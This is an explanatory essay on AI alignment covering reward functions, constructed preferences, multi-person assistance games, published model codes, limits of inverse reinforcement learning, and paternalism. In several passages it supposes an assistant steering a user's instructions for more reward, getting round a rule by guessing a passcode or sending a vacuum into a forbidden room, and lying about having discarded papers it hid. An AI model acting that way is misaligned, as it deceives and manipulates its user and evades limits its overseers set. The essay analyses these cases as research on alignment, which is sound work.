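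Reward functions also have a more technical limitation, even in ordinary errands. They usually add up a reward for each moment, based only on the state of the world at that moment and the action taken. Suppose Ana has promised her sister to keep some letters until Christmas. If the state records only where the letters are, no reward function over those states can distinguish keeping the promise from breaking it. An engineer can add "promised until Christmas" to the state, but only after realising that promises matter.

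### Preferences that depend on the question

Even when Ana does rank two things, her ranking does not include her reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences when they need them, from reasons and values. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best-known evidence for this.

In experiments published in 1971, participants saw pairs of bets with almost the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they looked at each bet separately and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

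In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the riskier bet at $5. No single scale of value can fit both the choice and the prices, because the choice ranks the safer bet higher and the prices rank it lower.

Boltzmann rationality can't easily explain the result, because random slips would produce reversals in both directions, and the opposite reversal was much rarer. A lack of real stakes doesn't explain it either, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers who played with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

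One common explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price and more on the odds when they choose. If so, they may still have a stable preference that one of the two questions distorts, but a machine would have to know which answer to trust. The bets in each pair were also close in value, and nobody would reverse a preference for $4,000 over $4. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people partly construct their preferences, especially when the options are close in value, but not the stronger claim that they have no preferences until someone asks.

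This means that how the assistant asks can determine whether an action gate opens. Suppose Ana would choose a clear desk over keeping some old letters, but would demand more money to give up the letters than to put up with the clutter. The assistant could become confident that she wants the desk cleared or that she wants the letters kept, depending on which question it chose to ask.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. An assistant with this model would record that Ana values the letters out of loyalty and the clear desk because it calms her. If a box of her sister's old school reports turned up, the assistant would have some basis for guessing how she would see them, which it would not get from a ranking of the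 letters above the clear desk. The paper suggests that language models could supply an approximate understanding of concepts such as loyalty, since behaviour alone may reveal too little about them.

### Standards for a role

The paper's proposal is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and other AI systems with the standards appropriate to their roles. The people affected would negotiate those standards. For example, a client expects her accountant to be accurate, keep her information confidential and warn her before anything risky, and she can complain if he doesn't. The accountant doesn't need to work out her whole philosophy of life before filing her tax return.

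*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains what could go wrong with the seemingly simpler approach of having each instruction give the assistant a new reward function. Suppose an assistant can earn a reward of up to 10 for tidying a desk and up to 4 for doing a tax return, and it cares about its total across all the tasks Ana gives it. It then gains 6 if it talks her out of the tax return and into another round of tidying, so it has an incentive to influence her instructions as well as to carry them out.

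The proposed remedy uses preferential gaps deliberately, building on Thornley's work on machines that don't resist shutdown. The assistant would rank different ways of tidying a desk, and different ways of doing a tax return, but would have no preference about which task Ana sets or when she changes it, so it would have no reason to steer her. According to the paper, it is still unclear how to build such preferences into large systems, so the remedy is not yet a working alternative to the assistance game.

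### When several people are affected

A rule about what "the human" wants assumes that there is only one human. Suppose Ana's desk is in a living room she shares with Ben, who is halfway through a jigsaw on it. Ana values a bare desk at 6, Ben values an undisturbed jigsaw at 4, and neither places any value on what the other wants. The assistant can't satisfy both of them.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that acts for several people. Its designers must choose how to combine what the people want, such as by adding up their rewards. In the living room, the sum is 6 for clearing the desk and 4 for leaving it, so the assistant puts the jigsaw away. But if Ben behaves as though the jigsaw were worth 10 to him, the assistant leaves it, and the true total falls from 6 to 4. Ana had no reason to mislead the robot in the two-player game, but when a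 robot acts for several people, each may gain by misleading it.

The paper derives an impossibility result for this setting from Gibbard's theorem in voting theory. Roughly, the theorem implies that any way of choosing among three or more outcomes either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards people for acting strategically. A machine that was better at reading behaviour would still have this problem, because people have an incentive to distort the behaviour it reads.

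Adding up people's rewards also requires a common scale. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten never changes the best choice for her alone, but it makes her win every dispute with Ben. It is hard to tell from her behaviour which scale is right, because a larger scale has the same effect on her choices as a higher beta.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) partly solved the incentive problem in a follow-up with the same main title. In their version, people first work for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts to increase their total reward. If people get a large enough share of the reward through their own work, that work reflects their true preferences. Ben could exaggerate only by spending evenings on jigsaws he doesn't much enjoy, and he would lose more than he gained. The condition is hardest to meet when the machine does nearly all the work, which is what people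 most want capable machines to do.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours agreeing on standards over adding up people's preferences. For example, Ana and Ben could agree that nobody clears away another person's unfinished project without asking. The assistant can follow that rule without knowing which of them cares more. This approach also allows different AI systems to follow different standards, instead of requiring one system to serve the combined preferences of humanity.

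People still bargain over rules they agree on, however. Ben can exaggerate his love of jigsaws when the two of them draw up the house rules, and Ana's sister has no say in a rule about her letters. The main advantage of agreed rules is that everyone can see them, object to them and change them, whereas few people could find out how much weight a machine had given their wishes, let alone contest it.

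### Two published codes

AI companies have begun to write such standards down. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. This partly agrees with the inference view, since it treats instructions as evidence of what people value.

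The Spec also gives instructions authority through a chain of command, which determines which one applies when they conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The model can use memories and earlier conversations to infer what someone intends, but there are limits on how it may use those inferences. By default, it approaches questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask it to argue from one perspective, but it should not assume they want this because it thinks that is what they would like to hear.

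Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases nobody anticipated. The passage also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks paternalism. Suppose a user asks for help with an angry email that she might later regret sending. The model can mention the risk and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will think later as a decision she has already made.

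OpenAI gave its reasons for this structure in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which concerned the previous version. One reason is that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a vast scale. The company also doubts that a clever enough model could manage with only a rule like "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about the trade-offs involved and greater intelligence doesn't settle them. A detailed public document at least gives people something specific to criticise.

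Microsoft's draft code is stricter about control. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 to set limits on how its in-house models behave (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

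Suppose Ana asks an assistant to shred some old bank statements, but the shredder needs a passcode that she hasn't given it. The assistant could probably guess the code, and it is nearly certain that she wouldn't mind. Under Microsoft's rule, it should stop and tell her that it couldn't finish, whereas an assistant that considered only her expected reward might well guess the code.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI tested its models' compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec and reported 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models have since replaced these models, but OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models still did not fully follow the Spec.

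### Whether interpretation brings inference back

Those who favour inference reply, with good reason, that nobody can follow an instruction without working out what it means. An assistant that took "clear the desk" literally would also carry away Ana's lamp and computer. The programs that took instructions literally in the CLIPS maze tests had the same weakness.

Norms need interpretation too. Suppose Ana has told the assistant never to enter her study while she is out, and the recycling bin is in there. Using the kitchen bin instead is a sensible alternative, but sending the robot vacuum into the study to push the bin out looks like a workaround. To tell these apart, the assistant must understand why Ana made the rule, whether to protect her privacy or to keep wheels off a new carpet. Mowshowitz notes that the Model Spec now forbids models from getting around restrictions by delegating or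 acting indirectly. No list can cover every case, though. Mowshowitz also complains that several principles already support the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases.

Supporters of norms largely accept that an assistant needs theory of mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that being helpful involves estimating a person's goals and then judging whether an action served those goals. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

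A norm can be written as a reward function with an enormous penalty for breaking it, as some defenders of reward functions might point out. This proves little because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes, even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. An observer may be able to describe the assistant's behaviour with a reward function, but it does not follow that the assistant should try to estimate Ana's reward function.

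The reply therefore removes most of the disagreement about intent but very little of the disagreement about reward functions. To interpret "clear the desk", the assistant has to know what Ana is trying to achieve this evening and what a few household rules are for, but not how she would weigh freedom against security, a question that may have no answer. So the need for interpretation supports the threshold reading but not the strict one.

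The two sides also still disagree about what a machine may do based on an inference. In an assistance game, an instruction is evidence about the person's reward, and strong enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. Under Microsoft's draft, the assistant may use inference to understand a rule but not to exempt itself from one. The drawback is that the bank statements stay unshredded even if Ana would happily have let the assistant guess the passcode. This is probably worth accepting where an error would be serious or hard to detect, since Carey's faulty robot showed that a machine can be confidently wrong about what people want. Being equally strict about a dirty coffee cup would mostly be a nuisance.

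Better interpretation helps least when people disagree. Even an assistant that understood both Ana and Ben perfectly would need a rule for deciding what happens to the jigsaw, such as a formula for adding up their rewards or an agreement between them.

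## Whether behaviour can show what a person wants

Even an assistant that serves only one person may be unable to work out everything she wants. Suppose Ana lives alone, has settled wishes, and lets her assistant watch everything she does for the rest of her life. Whether her behaviour could ever show everything she wants is a question of identifiability, which means whether a given kind of evidence, however plentiful, could single out one reward function.

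There are three obstacles to inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. An action that looks like evidence of a wish may be a mistake. And people care about many things that their choices never affect.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which introduced the method. If Ana's reward function gives zero to everything, whatever she does is optimal, because nothing else would have been better. So a machine that assumes only that she acts optimally cannot rule out that she wants nothing.

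Boltzmann rationality excludes this case, since someone who wanted nothing would act at random and Ana files her papers far more often than chance. It does not exclude potential shaping, a way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour, which Ng and colleagues had described in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As in the assistance game, s and s′ are the current and next states, a is the action, and γ discounts later rewards. Φ can assign any number to each state. The new function adds γΦ when the agent enters a state and subtracts Φ when the agent leaves it one step later. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by an extra factor of γ and the two terms cancel exactly.

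Ana usually puts her sister's letters in a box in the hall and takes them up to a drawer the next day. Getting a letter into the drawer is worth 10 to her. With γ at 0.9, using the box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in total. Carrying a letter straight upstairs is worth only 8, because it means a special trip. Let Φ be 10 for a letter in the box and 0 anywhere else.

| Step | Ana's real reward | Shaped reward |
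|---|---|---|
| Desk to box | 0 | 9 |
| Box to drawer | 10 | 0 |
| Desk straight to drawer | 8 | 8 |
| Box back to desk | 0 | −10 |

The shaped function describes a woman who loves putting letters in boxes and gets nothing from having them safely in a drawer. But using the box is still worth 9 in total, and the function predicts everything Ana does, including how often she slips.

This error is harmless as long as the assistant handles the same letters in the same house. Suppose a new cleaner then starts emptying the hall box into the recycling every evening. If a lost letter is worth 0, Ana's real reward is now 8 for the trip upstairs and 0 for the box. An assistant that had stored the shaped numbers as rewards for actions would still assign a reward of 9 to using the box, so the letters would end up in the recycling.

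Storing rewards for outcomes would prevent this, because the bonus would then depend on the letter still being in the box. But rewards for outcomes are ambiguous in another way, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call S′-redistribution. When Ana posts a letter, it has a 90% chance of arriving. She values an arrival at 10 and a loss at −10, which averages 8. A function that gave 7 to an arrival and 17 to a loss would also average 8, and would predict the same choices as long as nothing she did affected the odds. If the postal service began losing half the letters, her real average would fall to 0 and the other function's average would rise to 12. An assistant with the wrong function would post more letters as the service got worse.

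Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of evidence leave open even in unlimited quantities:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known beta | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann errors | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
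| The same comparisons without errors | The strength of preferences, to a degree that depends on the setting |

All but the last are enough to find the best plan in the setting where the machine learned. Error-free comparisons can fall short when outcomes are uncertain, because they reveal only which option is better. If a person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, her choices also reveal how much better one is, provided her errors follow the Boltzmann pattern exactly.

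The table also favours asking over watching. "Would you rather the letter arrived or got lost?" settles something that no amount of posting could.

However, Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function that perfectly fits behaviour in one setting can assign any values at all to actions in a new setting, wherever the odds of their outcomes have changed.

Recent work has mostly made these limits more precise. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula that generates every reward function consistent with a close relative of Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For any choice of numbers for how good it is to be in each state, exactly one reward function fits both the numbers and the behaviour. The paper chooses among the candidates by assuming the true rewards have a simple structure. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends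 the result on potential shaping from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), when rewards depend on states but not actions, behaviour can determine them up to a constant in some environments but not all.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these results with similar ones in economics. Part of the difficulty is that there are more unknown rewards than independent numbers to infer them from. If Ana can do three things with a letter, there are three unknown rewards, but her behaviour provides only two independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions must add up to one. Economists often supply the missing number by fixing the reward of one action in every state. A 2026 study of serial fiction, for example, assumed that a reader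 who quits gets zero reward from then on.

It is reasonable to assume that closing an app is worth zero to someone, but less reasonable to assume that leaving a letter on the desk is worth zero to Ana, because the clutter may annoy her. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous". A model with the wrong fixed value can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make false predictions about a new situation.

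### Watching in more than one setting

The cleaner also gives the assistant a chance to learn. Once Ana hears about the recycling, she starts carrying her letters upstairs. The shaped function rewards putting letters in the box, so if it were right, she would have kept doing that. After a few evenings, that function is very unlikely.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of environmental rules reveals the reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is best for one person. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that just two environments with sufficiently different rules are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, as Rawat and Rust report.

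In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A version whose learned reward depended on how the original body moved failed completely. Another version, which used a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the body, learned to crawl.

This is a good answer to potential shaping, but it depends on what Ana believes. If nobody tells her about the cleaner, she will keep using the box, and the assistant may conclude that she likes boxes. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the real odds, which is a strong assumption. There are also limits to how much variety an assistant can arrange, since it can't, for example, start a fire to see which letters Ana saves.

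### When a wish looks like a mistake

Everything so far depends on the assumption that Ana tends to act in ways that get her what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without it. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into behaviour, and asked which pairs could explain what she does.

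In the Boltzmann formula, beta describes the planner. An Ana who wants her papers kept and has a beta of 2 files each sheet with probability 0.881. Now imagine an Ana who wants the papers gone but has a beta of −2, so that she reliably does the opposite of what would serve her. For her, filing has a Q of 0 and binning has a Q of 1. She files a sheet with probability

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.881

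Each sheet is equally likely under both hypotheses, so no number of sheets can change the odds between them.

The assistant can assume that people with a negative beta are rare. Suppose it gives them a prior of 1%, and Ana bins one sheet after another. Its confidence that she wants the papers gone rises towards 99% but never exceeds it. With the payoffs used earlier, discarding the pile without asking requires about 99.1% confidence, so the assistant always has to ask. With a prior of 0.1%, it would discard the pile after seeing three sheets. The assistant could not learn which prior was right from anything Ana does with her papers.

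Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is much more general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply output the behaviour. All of these explanations therefore fit Ana's filing:

- She wants the papers kept and is fairly good at getting what she wants.
- She wants them gone and is equally good at thwarting herself.
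- She wants nothing and files out of habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and fails every time.

Watching her in more settings doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine has a description of what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on a worst-case result that applies if any reward function could be the true one. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

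Goals and beliefs raise a similar difficulty. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that one can interpret any system as pursuing some goal in light of some beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. There are usually many such interpretations.

### Why simplicity is not enough

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program can compute Ana's behaviour from any pair that explains it, by running the planner on the rewards. With a few more lines of code, it can turn that behaviour into an explanation in which she wants nothing, or one in which she wants to do exactly what she does, so these explanations can be only slightly longer than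 the shortest one. The explanation in which she thwarts herself needs just two extra minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner.

A realistic explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's own social security numbers, can influence what they will pay for things. A realistic planner would have to reproduce the size of this effect, which is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

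The argument has gaps. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support the claim that realistic explanations are more complex, but they present it as a conjecture. Rohin Shah, introducing a post in which Armstrong explains the theorem, finds the proof suggestive but says it does not clearly extend to the simplicity penalties used in machine learning.

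Armstrong's post also describes a simple agent whose entire program we know. It keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a second button instead. Flipping the switch might be like brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its wishes, or like freeing it from a tiresome social obligation, or it might change what the agent enjoys. Each reading implies different wants, even though the program is the same.

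Many of the rival explanations are plainly silly, and a commenter on the post argued that a machine could easily discard them. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, but some of the rival reward functions imply that the commenter would have preferred to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular function is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Supplying enough examples to exclude them all would amount to building the right function by hand. The commenter answered that a much smaller proportion of the remaining functions would be harmful. The practical importance of the theorem depends on that proportion, which neither of them could quantify.

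They agree that the machine needs some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

### Where the assumptions could come from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made much the same point in 2015 in describing what he called the "easy goal inference problem". He called it easy because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any situation. The problem is still hard because a model can predict her perfectly without separating her wants from her mistakes.

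One option is to assume a particular model of how people decide, but the wrong model can lead to the opposite conclusion about what they want. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million only if a nearly perfect predictor expected the person to take it alone. If someone takes only the second box, hoping for the million, a machine that treats the contents as fixed may infer that she dislikes money, because she seems to be turning down a free $1,000.

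Ordinary biases can mislead a machine just as badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

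Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which meant predicting the route a simulated person would take, given a map and the rewards on it. Some of these people couldn't plan far ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping off course. The researchers still needed an assumption to get around the theorem, because someone who thwarts herself in the same way on every task is as consistent as someone who doesn't. In one version, they told the network what the person wanted on some of the tasks. In another, they began by assuming that people act nearly optimally.

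Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned inaccurately, which hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. The researchers concluded that it was better to use an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person. A modern network might plan more accurately, so the result is weak evidence against learning biases today.

A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever she wants, so her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads towards where she thinks the larger reward is, so her choice reveals that location.

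People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. A machine could take these assumptions from psychology or from what people write. People often label their own actions as mistakes in writing, with remarks like "I meant to save it but I pressed the wrong button". A machine could learn from such labels without contradicting the theorem, but it would have to assume that they are generally right.

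Speech is behaviour too, so if Ana thwarted herself thoroughly enough, she would also say the opposite of what she wanted. The assistant has to assume that she usually means what she says, and to know when she doesn't. In one thought experiment, an alien visitor decides that people are sincere when they speak emotionally in public, because its own species is. It has some evidence for this, since people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and generally act in line with the praise. When someone takes the alien aside and calmly explains its mistake, it disregards the explanation because it has learned not to trust calm, private speech.

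A language model trained on human writing starts out much closer to people than the alien does, but there may still be no single set of human assumptions for it to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which the order of questions affected how people described their own values.

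### How far a small error spreads

Borrowed assumptions will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much such errors matter. They measured the distance between the inferred and real reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

The machine can be wrong about the size of beta by any amount and still reach a distance of 0, because beta only multiplies Q. This result applies only to positive values of beta, and the Ana with a beta of −2 shows how much the sign matters.

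Other errors are much worse. If the machine is at all wrong about γ or about how actions affect the world, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two functions are nearly unrelated. If the behaviour it observes differs at all from what its model of the person implies, it cannot guarantee any distance below 1. These results apply to Boltzmann rationality and its closest relatives.

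Potential shaping explains the result for γ. A machine that assumes a γ of 0.90 cannot rule out that Ana gets a reward of 900 for putting a letter in the box and loses 1,000 for taking it out one step later. The two cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 is 0. If her real γ is 0.91, they instead add up to −10, which could easily outweigh anything she feels about the letter.

Skalse and Abate's results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case. Under a sensible prior, a reward of 900 for boxing a letter would be extremely unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problem, as long as the restricted set still contained the true one.

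Inverse reinforcement learning can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But routes are a favourable case, because future trips mostly use roads that already appear in the data, and a driver who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it.

### Wants that no choice reveals

Ana hopes that a former neighbour is happy, but she will never see the neighbour again and can do nothing to help or harm her. A reward function that includes the neighbour's happiness therefore predicts the same behaviour as one that leaves it out. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn human values, points out that this would be true even of a perfectly rational person, because people's choices do not show what they want for things they cannot affect.

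Asking people helps, but only with what they notice. In the essay's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the press has reported, so a mass grave appears in the pictures and she ranks that world low. In another, the genocide went unreported, so she sees nothing wrong in the pictures. The AI might conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

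She cares about the people, not the pictures, but she can only infer how the people are. The essay calls things inferred this way latent variables and argues that human values are mostly about them. Some of these things may not exist. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. The "pointers problem" is to work out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's mental model of it.

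More ordinary wishes can raise the same question. Ana wants to keep her sister's letters but has never had to decide whether that means the paper or the words. If the ink is fading, the assistant could scan the letters and store the files. To know whether that counts as keeping them, it would have to match her idea of a letter to one of several things in its own, more detailed model of the world. If it used her model instead, it would adopt her mistakes about how ink and paper age.

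According to the essay, the problem isn't hopeless. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could discover the pattern that trees form, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Much of what people care about probably forms such patterns too, unlike ghosts.

Inferring values from other values could fill some of these gaps. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, which began as a workshop poster in 2023, gives a formula for doing so. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

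V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

In its simplest form, the impact works out as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Ana has never thought about fireproof boxes. Suppose the letters surviving is worth 100 more to her than losing them, and she would expect such a box to raise their chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.99. The impact is 100 × 0.04 = 4. If she would also find the box ugly, with an r of −1, its total value to her is 3.

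Knowing why someone wants something also helps a machine predict what they will want when circumstances change. A machine that sees a woman get a flu vaccination might conclude that she likes being vaccinated. If it knows that she only wants to avoid the flu, it can predict that she would not want the vaccine if she were already immune.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. People can predict a great deal about strangers in this way, but the calculation needs some values to start from, and these must come from behaviour, what people say, or assumptions about human nature. If the assistant has Ana's wishes about the letters backwards, the formula gives the fireproof box an impact of −4, and the error spreads to everything calculated from it. The formula also leaves r(o) unexplained. Ana's hope that her old neighbour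 is happy isn't a means to anything else, so it falls entirely within that term.

### What an assistant can still do

These results show that a machine that has to rely on behaviour alone cannot meet the requirement in its strict reading. However long it watched Ana, it could establish her whole reward function only by making assumptions it could not test by watching. She may still have wishes, and some guesses about them may still be better than others.

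The threshold reading still holds, because many decisions don't depend on which explanation of Ana's behaviour is right. Every pair of wants and planner that fits her behaviour perfectly also gives the same prediction of what she will do next. An assistant that files a sheet because she would have filed it therefore doesn't need to know which pair is right. It needs to know what she wants when it goes beyond what she would do herself, for example by sorting ten years of papers overnight or correcting what it takes to be her mistake.

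Economists have found a similar division. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data, while others depend on the assumptions used to choose between those functions. An assistant could therefore keep several reward functions that fit, act when the same action is best under all of them, and ask when it isn't. Ana's real rewards and the shaped ones lead to the same choice about the hall box until the cleaner arrives. After that they lead to different choices, so the assistant should ask Ana before it leaves another letter there.

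## When inferred wishes override stated ones

Asking Ana a question helps only if the assistant is prepared to act on her answer. Suppose it asks what to do with the papers on her desk and she says, "Throw it all away." From what it knows of her, the assistant predicts with 90% confidence that she will regret this. It must then either do something she will probably wish it hadn't or substitute its judgement for hers about her own papers.

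### What counts as paternalism

Overriding someone for her own good is paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act or omission is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

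Dworkin counts lying as interference, as well as force, and also withholding information that someone has a right to. So an assistant that tells Ana it has thrown the papers away, but hides them in a cupboard in case she changes her mind, is acting paternalistically even if she never finds out. If it keeps some of them because they belong to Ben, it is not acting paternalistically, because it is protecting him rather than Ana.

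The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

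Philosophers disagree about what to do if the man knows the bridge is unsafe. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows what he is doing, and would let him go on if he does, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

Paternalists also disagree about whether to interfere with people's ends. Weak paternalists interfere only when someone's chosen means are likely to defeat her own ends, while strong paternalists also interfere when the ends seem mistaken or irrational. On the weak view, we may stop someone from jumping out of a window if he thinks he will float to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

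Ana could be wrong about her means or her end. If she has forgotten that her sister's letters are in the pile, throwing it all away is a bad means to her end of getting rid of rubbish. If she has decided to get rid of the letters after a quarrel, an assistant that saves them replaces her end with a different one.

Overriding Ana's stated wish would still be paternalism under Dworkin's definition, which covers interference for the sake of a person's own values, even though a designer might say that the assistant is only serving her deeper values. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls such interference internal paternalism because the standard by which she is mistaken comes from her own point of view, including her "true" or "ideal" self. Almost any override by a machine that infers preferences would fit this description.

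### Obey, warn, delay or refuse

In the earlier desk example, rightly discarding the papers was worth 10 and wrongly discarding them was worth −100. If regret means that discarding them was wrong, obeying Ana is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 and leaving the papers alone is worth 0, so the assistant should refuse. But by the same calculation, it should refuse whenever the chance of regret is above 1 in 11, and few people would want an assistant that overruled them so readily.

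The calculation leaves out why she would regret it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ana has forgotten about the letters, a 10% chance that she remembers them and means what she says but will be sorry later, and a 10% chance that she remembers them and will be glad they are gone. The assistant can ask her, "Your sister's letters are in there. Do you want those to go too?" If she had forgotten them, she will say no, so a yes means that she remembered them, and the chance of regret falls from 90% to 50%.

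Refusing still has the higher expected payoff, because 50% is far above 1 in 11. A soft paternalist would obey, since Ana has now shown that she knows what she is doing. Obeying seems better, because the remaining doubt is about how she will feel later, and only she can judge whether being free of the letters tonight is worth the risk of missing them.

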